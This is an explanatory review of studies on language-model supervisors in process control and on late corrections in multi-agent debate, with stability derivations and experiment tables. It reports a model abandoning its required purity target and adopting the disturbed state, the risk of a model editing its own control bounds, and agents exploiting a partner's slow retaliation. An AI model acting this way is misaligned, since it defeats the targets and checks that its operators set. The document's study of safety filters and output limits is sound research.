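In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) compared a language-model supervisor with conventional control on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose purity targets for an MPC controller every five minutes, and the baseline was the same kind of controller with fixed targets. Rosenthal added up the size of the purity error over each run and compared the 95th percentiles of these totals, which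 describe unusually bad runs.

The language model lowered the error from 162 to 59 when the column started away from its targets. When the column started on target and had to withstand a disturbance, the language model raised the error about tenfold, from 0.38 to 3.90. With a different model, Nemotron-3-Super, only 33 of 800 runs of the first task finished, so the advantage there may not carry over to other models. Nemotron was also worse than conventional control at withstanding disturbances, though by a smaller factor.

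DeepSeek sometimes abandoned the required purity and adopted the column's current, disturbed state as its new target. At one operating point this happened in six of ten runs. A simple loop shows why it is harmful. Suppose a controller removes half the distance to its target r at each step while a disturbance adds 0.1:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5·(r − x(t)) + 0.1.

With the target r fixed at 0, the state x settles at 0.2. If the supervisor always sets r to the latest x, the correction disappears and x rises by 0.1 at every step without limit. The controller is stable for any fixed target, but the supervisor has added a second loop, from the state to the target and back, with a gain of 1. Making the supervisor decide slowly is not enough on its own to prevent this growth in x.

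Adding one line to the prompt removed the behavior in all ten runs. Rosenthal also tried a safety filter that simulated each proposal 30 minutes ahead. The filter limited the drift but did not reverse it, because it fell back to the last target it had accepted, which had already drifted.

### Limiting the outputs instead of predicting the errors

The main objection to applying these theorems to language models is that nobody knows how to measure the constants. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that this may be difficult, and they set the ambiguity of instructions in ordinary language to zero. Du and Chan note that a model can be confident when it is wrong, so one cannot infer its error rate from its stated probabilities.

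One reply is that engineers do not have to predict a model's errors if they limit its output. If the software accepts only setpoints between 19 and 21 degrees, no accepted setpoint can be more than 2 degrees from the best one in that range, however unreliable the model is. The same approach works for part of each item in the stability budget.

| Cost | What software can limit | What depends on the process |
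|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, L_θρ | How fast parameters change (ρ) | L_θ |
| Changes of goal, L_dη | How fast the goal changes (η) | L_d |
| Delay, βτ̄ | How long the system waits for an answer (τ̄) | β |
| Switching, ln ν/τ | How often the agent switches (1/τ) | ν |

A time limit on agents' answers helps only if the system has a safe fallback when time runs out. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which agents propose ways to recover from equipment faults, and a simulation checks each plan before use. If the agents find no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over. The tests used simulations of a mixing unit and a chemical reactor.

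*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested limits of this kind on a real plant in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. A fixed program checked every command from an agent to confirm that the agent was allowed to change that setting, that the value was within range, and that no person had recently changed anything. The program also limited the size of each step and the total change per hour, and enforced a wait between changes. The agents brought the controlled variable into its target range in 12 of 14 live runs. This result is encouraging, but 14 runs on one plant are too few to reveal rare failures.

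The limits on step size and timing matter because a range alone can allow large swings. Suppose a controller corrects 0.8 of the error but uses a reading that is one step old:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.8·(x(t−1) − r(t)).

This loop is stable for any fixed setpoint r. But if a supervisor may choose any r between −1 and 1 at every step, changes timed to the loop's own oscillations can push x to about 6. If the supervisor has to let the loop settle before each change, x never goes beyond about 2.5. If each change is also at most 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.4.

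A permitted setpoint may also be impossible to reach. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature target that a plant cannot meet because its cooling is already at maximum. A range check would accept this target, but a simulation of the plant could show that it is unreachable.

A language model that adjusts a controller must not be able to remove its own limits. In *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026), a language model adjusts a robot's controller to suit the terrain, and it can edit settings that include the bounds on the control inputs. A separate safety check governs these edits, so any guarantee depends on that check and not on the current bounds.

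Limits on outputs also don't make the answers good. In the loop whose target followed its state, restricting r to between −1 and 1 would stop the drift, but x would settle at 1.2 instead of 0.2. The supervisor would keep setting r to the worst permitted target, and the controller would hold the process there.

Even with software limits, γ and the last column of the table remain unknown. They describe the process and its controllers rather than the language model, and engineers can sometimes measure what they need. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates a minimum dwell time from recorded data for linear systems whose equations are unknown, and uses a fallback controller until there are enough data. For an agent that works with files, websites and people, an operator can limit how often the agent changes its tools or plan, but has no model for calculating how low that limit must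 be.

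## Checking agents that respond late, June to September 2026

An engineer who wants to calculate limits for a group of agents needs a model of how the agents respond to one another. Igor Itkin proposed one in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) for a common arrangement, in which a checker corrects the agents' answers. The agents may change their answers while the checker reads a claim, looks up evidence and writes a reply. In the model, late corrections can make errors swing wider and wider. It is still unknown whether this happens among real language models, because a program dictated the corrections in the only language-model experiment that produced wide swings.

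### Debate plus a late correction

Each agent's answer is a single number, and e_i(t) is its distance from the truth in round t. At least one agent has verified evidence and always holds the true answer. Every other agent i follows

e_i(t+1) = e_i(t) + η·Σ a_ij·(e_j(t) − e_i(t)) − β·e_i(t−δ) + f_i.

The sum represents debate, in which the agent moves toward each neighbor j by an amount that depends on the step size η and the weight a_ij. The next term is the checker's correction, which subtracts a share β of the agent's error from δ rounds earlier. The earlier models of error spread did not include this delay. The last term, f_i, is a constant push away from the truth caused by a persistent fault.

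Suppose two agents read each other and a third agent that holds the truth, and each moves a tenth of the way toward both of the others in every round. Without a fault,

e₁(t+1) = 0.8·e₁(t) + 0.1·e₂(t) − β·e₁(t−δ)

e₂(t+1) = 0.8·e₂(t) + 0.1·e₁(t) − β·e₂(t−δ).

Adding the equations gives one for the sum s of the errors, and subtracting them gives one for the difference d:

s(t+1) = 0.9·s(t) − β·s(t−δ)

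d(t+1) = 0.7·d(t) − β·d(t−δ).

Neither equation contains the other's variable, so each can be solved separately. The same works for any number of agents, provided that influence is mutual (a_ij = a_ji) and the checker applies the same β to everyone. The debate terms then form a symmetric matrix called the grounded Laplacian, whose eigenvalues μ are real. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors, or mode, and its size x follows

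x(t+1) = a·x(t) − β·x(t−δ), where a = 1 − ημ.

A mode with a small μ is slow, because debate does little to reduce it. In the example's slow mode, both agents are wrong in the same direction.

### How strong a late correction can be

With a delay of one round, substituting x(t) = z^t gives

z² − a·z + β = 0.

The two roots multiply to β. If β is 1 or more, at least one root has an absolute value of 1 or more, and the error does not die out. If β is below 1, complex roots both have absolute value √β, which is also below 1. Real roots are both positive and add up to a, so for a between 0 and 1 each is below 1. The limit is therefore β = 1. (If agents move too far toward their neighbors in each round, a can be negative and a further condition applies.)

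For a longer delay the equation is z^δ·(z − a) = −β. At the edge of stability, z lies on the unit circle at some angle θ. In the slowest possible mode, a is almost 1, and the distance from z to 1 is 2·sin(θ/2), which must equal β. The angles of the two factors must add up to π, because −β is negative:

δθ + (π + θ)/2 = π.

This gives θ = π/(2δ + 1), and the limit is

β = 2·sin(π/(4δ + 2)).

Itkin proves that a mode whose *a* is between 0 and 1 first becomes unstable through this kind of swinging, and that a stronger correction never makes it stable again. This formula underlies the introductory example of a corrector that reads an old error.

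| Delay in rounds | Limit on β | Length of one full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 rounds |
| 3 | 0.445 | 14 rounds |
| 5 | 0.285 | 22 rounds |
| 10 | 0.149 | 42 rounds |

When the delay is two rounds or more, debate with an agent that holds the truth raises the limit slightly. In the two-agent example with a delay of two rounds, the limit is 0.647 for the sum and 0.709 for the difference, so the sum, which is the slower mode, sets the limit for the group.

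Stronger correction reduces the error that a fault causes. If a fault pushes both agents by 0.05 per round, they settle at an error of 0.05/(0.1 + β), where β is the strength of the correction. The error is 0.1 for β = 0.4 and 0.071 for β = 0.6. But at β = 0.6, strengthening the correction by 8% would make the loop unstable.

The limit on β is lower if the debate is also late. Suppose each agent compares its neighbors' answers from two rounds ago with its own answer from that same round. The strengths of debate and correction then add, so ημ + β must stay below 0.618 for every mode. The fast mode now sets the limit. In the example its ημ is 0.3, so β must be below 0.318.

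### Older results on delay

The formula is 50 years old. Matsunaga's *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0* (1999) gives it in the equivalent form 2·cos(kπ/(2k + 1)) for a delay of k steps. Matsunaga credits it to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976), published in a population biology journal, and to Kuruklis's *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-ax_n+bx_{n-k}=0* (1994), which covers any value of a.

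Control theorists had also studied delay in networks. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) presents a 2004 theorem about agents that continuously average their values with their neighbors'. If every comparison is delayed by τ, the agents reach the average if and only if τ is below π/(2λ), where λ is the network's largest eigenvalue. Networks with highly connected hubs have a large λ, so they tolerate little delay. *Robustness of Leader-Follower Networked Dynamical Systems* (Pirani, Moradi Shahrivar and colleagues, 2016) gives the largest tolerable delay for groups in which some agents hold fixed values. Itkin adapted these ideas to discrete rounds with a separate, late correction.

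These limits depend on an agent using an old value of its own state. But *Consensus in Multi-Agent Systems with Uniform and Nonuniform Communication Delays* (2026) argues that real agents can access their own state with essentially no delay. According to *New Results on Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms* (2020), it is well known that if only the neighbors' values are late, agents in a sufficiently connected network still agree under any bounded delay.

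The wording of a correction can therefore matter more than its speed. Suppose the true figure is 100 and an agent has written 140. The checker replies "lower it by 40", but by the time the reply arrives, the agent has already changed the figure to 100, and following the advice lowers it to 60. If the checker had written "the right figure is 100", the agent would have left it at 100. When agents move a fraction β of the way from their current answer to a stated target, each move multiplies the error by 1 − β, and a late message only delays the improvement.

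### Where to put a few checkers

An operator with only a few checkers has to choose which agents they will correct. Itkin scores each choice by a number H. To compute H, take the amount by which a steady push of size 1 on each agent would shift that agent's own answer, and add these amounts together. Equivalently, H is the trace of M⁻¹, where M combines the debate network, a weak pull toward the truth on every agent, and an extra pull on the agents with checkers.

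The proposed method adds one checker at a time, always where it lowers H most. A checker lowers H by less when others are already in place, which guarantees the method at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reduction. *Minimizing Convergence Error in Multi-Agent Systems via Leader Selection* (Clark, Alomair and colleagues, 2013) used the same property to choose leaders in a network.

In a simulation of three groups of five agents joined by bridges, placing eight checkers this way lowered H from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement did nearly as well, lowering it to 2.5, and choosing the best-connected agents lowered it to 2.9.

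The guarantee doesn't cover the actual error caused by a particular fault. One example is a chain of three agents with links of strength 1, a pull of 0.1 toward the truth on each agent, and one checker of strength 1. H is 3.9 with the checker in the middle and 4.3 with it at an end, so the method picks the middle. But if a steady fault of size 1 pushes only on the agent at one end, the total squared error is 3.3 with the checker in the middle and 1.4 with it at that end. H also doesn't account for delay, so a low H doesn't by itself mean the loop is stable. Itkin has not tested the method with language models.

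### The simulation and the dictated corrections

Itkin first simulated eight agents with a correction that levels off when the error is large. For delays of one, two and three rounds, lasting swings appeared at correction strengths 1.7% above the predicted limits. The June version attributed this gap to the leveling off, but leveling off does not affect very small errors, so it should not move the limit. The September version says only that the swings began near the predicted limits, to the precision allowed by the spacing of the tested strengths. The simulation confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about language models.

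The next experiment used six language models and eight questions with numerical answers, each run three times. Three agents debated, and a program that knew the true answer b* gave each of them a suggestion:

suggestion = current answer − α·(old answer − b*).

The agents' instructions were to follow the suggestion and their peers, and not to use outside knowledge. With α = 0.5, the model predicts stability without delay and instability at a delay of five rounds, where the stability limit on α is 0.285. The table shows the share of runs in which the group's average answer went clearly past the truth in either direction.

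| Model | No delay | Delay of five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 96% |
| Phi-4 | 4% | 96% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0% | 58% |

For five of the six models, the error also varied more at the longer delay on all eight questions. For Qwen3.6-35B, the error's standard deviation rose from 0.055 to 0.265, measured relative to a scale set for each question.

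The delay clearly had an effect, but Itkin calls the comparison exploratory. The original plan was to analyze only runs in which the answer moved more than a set amount. Under that rule, Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B have no undelayed runs left to compare.

Overshooting the true value is also not a sign of instability. With α = 0.2 and a delay of five rounds, which is below the stability limit, an error of 1 swings to −0.6, then to 0.34, and dies out. These runs had only 22 states, about one full swing, which is too few to tell a swing that dies out from one that lasts.

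The program's formula builds the late correction into the experiment. If the agents had followed its suggestions exactly, the formula alone would have determined the result, taking an initial error of 1 to −2.25 and then 4.6 within the run. The June version reported that errors in the real debates stayed far smaller than this, so the agents did not simply copy the suggestions. But a checker that writes objections in its own words may not produce corrections that follow this formula.

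### What changed between June and September

In June, Itkin presented these results as confirmation that the predicted oscillations occur in real debates. Itkin withdrew that interpretation in the revision of 16 September. The revised conclusion is that the agents can transmit a correction signal supplied by outside code, which does not show that the same behavior occurs in ordinary fact-checking.

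The revision also reports an indexing error. The program counted delays from the answer it was about to produce instead of the latest existing one, so runs labeled with delays of 1 and 6 had delays of 0 and 5. At α = 0.5, the shorter delay is still stable and the longer one unstable. At α = 1.5, the June version classed the shorter delay as unstable because α must be below 1 for stability with a delay of one round. With no delay the limit is 2, so that run is stable, and its error halves each round while alternating in sign.

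The September version also withdraws other claims from June. One was that equal delays in debate and checking are the worst design, which Itkin says is not true in general. Itkin also acknowledges that the raw responses from the numerical experiment were not saved, so nobody can check how often the program misread an answer.

### Factual questions

The June version included debates on factual questions in which longer delays did not make the error vary more. Its explanation was that a distance from the truth can't be negative, so the error has no room to overshoot. The September version gives a counterexample. If a fault adds 1 to the error each round and the checker subtracts the previous round's error, up to a maximum of 2, the error repeats 0, 1, 2, 2, 1, 0 forever without going below zero.

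Itkin then ran a new study with 400 questions from the PsiloQA and TruthfulQA datasets, using correct delays and saving every response. The table gives the share of each kind of answer in the later part of the debates. About 1% of the answers were too ambiguous to classify.

| Dataset and delay | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA, none | 59.8% | 11.8% | 27.4% |
| PsiloQA, five rounds | 61.2% | 11.1% | 26.7% |
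| TruthfulQA, none | 78.1% | 7.8% | 12.8% |
| TruthfulQA, five rounds | 79.1% | 7.8% | 11.6% |

The study was meant to test whether delay makes the error swing more, but because of the missing answers, it couldn't establish even whether delay increases or decreases the swing. If an agent alternates between the right answer and "I don't know", its error stays constant when refusals count as right and swings as far as possible when they count as wrong. Only 18 of the 400 questions had a complete set of right-or-wrong scores at both delays.

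The only clear difference was a 1.2 percentage point drop in refusals on TruthfulQA, which Itkin looked for after seeing earlier results. A separate measure, how much the share of wrong answers fluctuated, did not clearly change, and its 95% intervals include increases of at most about 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is some evidence against a large effect in this setting, but the study tested only one model and had no condition without a checker.

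### Delay in other groups of agents

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, observed agents that responded late working against each other on a running 5G system with a simulated radio link. One agent reserved more capacity for urgent traffic when that traffic slowed down. The other cut total capacity to save energy when some looked unused. Together they caused repeated swings in the capacity allocation that neither caused alone, though in two of five repetitions the energy-saving limit did not move again under a second period of load. Both agents followed simple rules instead of using language models, so the danger shown here comes from how the agents were combined.

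Their remedy includes a dwell time longer than the loop's delay, so that an agent sees the result of one change before making another. Together with checks on each proposed change, this cut the swings from 8.4 blocks of radio capacity to 0.4 but did not make the urgent traffic faster. In Itkin's model without debate, a checker that waited in the same way would be stable for any β below 2, but with a delay of five rounds it could correct only once every six rounds.

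Language models may respond to delay in ways that no fixed formula describes. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of agents played a game in which each could cooperate with or exploit the other. Cooperation fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, then partly recovered at 15 and 20. The prompt stated the delay, and some agents exploited their partner's slow retaliation. An agent told that a correction is old might likewise give it less weight, which would weaken the correction just when the control model predicts trouble.

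### Testing the assumptions

A single number can reasonably describe a cost estimate or a risk score, which can be too high or too low. It describes most factual answers badly because they don't lie on a scale. For example, an agent that wrongly names Lyon as the capital of France can't overshoot the correct answer, Paris.

The model also assumes that agents respond in proportion to the correction. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) instead describes an agent's response as two decisions: whether to treat the incoming content as authoritative, and what to write if it does not. An agent that accepts some corrections completely and ignores others has no fixed β.

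Influence between agents often runs one way, for example from a manager to a worker. The eigenvalues can then be complex, and Matsunaga proves that complex eigenvalues lower the limit when all the terms are equally late. For three agents that influence one another in a one-way circle, with every comparison two rounds late, the limit falls from 0.618 to 0.416.

Finally, the checker in the model has the correct answer. If its answer is instead off by c, the two-agent example with β = 0.4 settles at an error of 0.8c, even though the loop is just as stable as before. A checker also can't easily avoid doing harm. Hu points out in *One Axis, No Brake* that deciding whether to block a harmful revision amounts to knowing whether the original answer was right.

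### An experiment that could settle the question

In a decisive test, a real checker would read evidence and write corrections in its own words. The questions would have numerical answers, and the agents would have to give a number in every round so that refusals could not obscure the result. Before the main test, the researchers would use a separate set of questions to measure how much of an error the agents remove after one correction, and from this predict the longest safe delay.

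For example, if the agents removed 40% of the error, the formula would predict that swings die out at a delay of three rounds but persist at four, where the limit is 34.7%. A run of 100 rounds would cover about five full swings, enough to tell the two cases apart. The researchers would assign delays at random, include debates without a checker, and repeat the test on several current models.

They would also compare corrections that state a change with corrections that state the right answer. If lasting swings appeared near the predicted delay and disappeared when the checker stated the right answer, late correction would be the likely cause. If variation rose gradually with delay, or appeared just as often without a checker, the model would not explain it.
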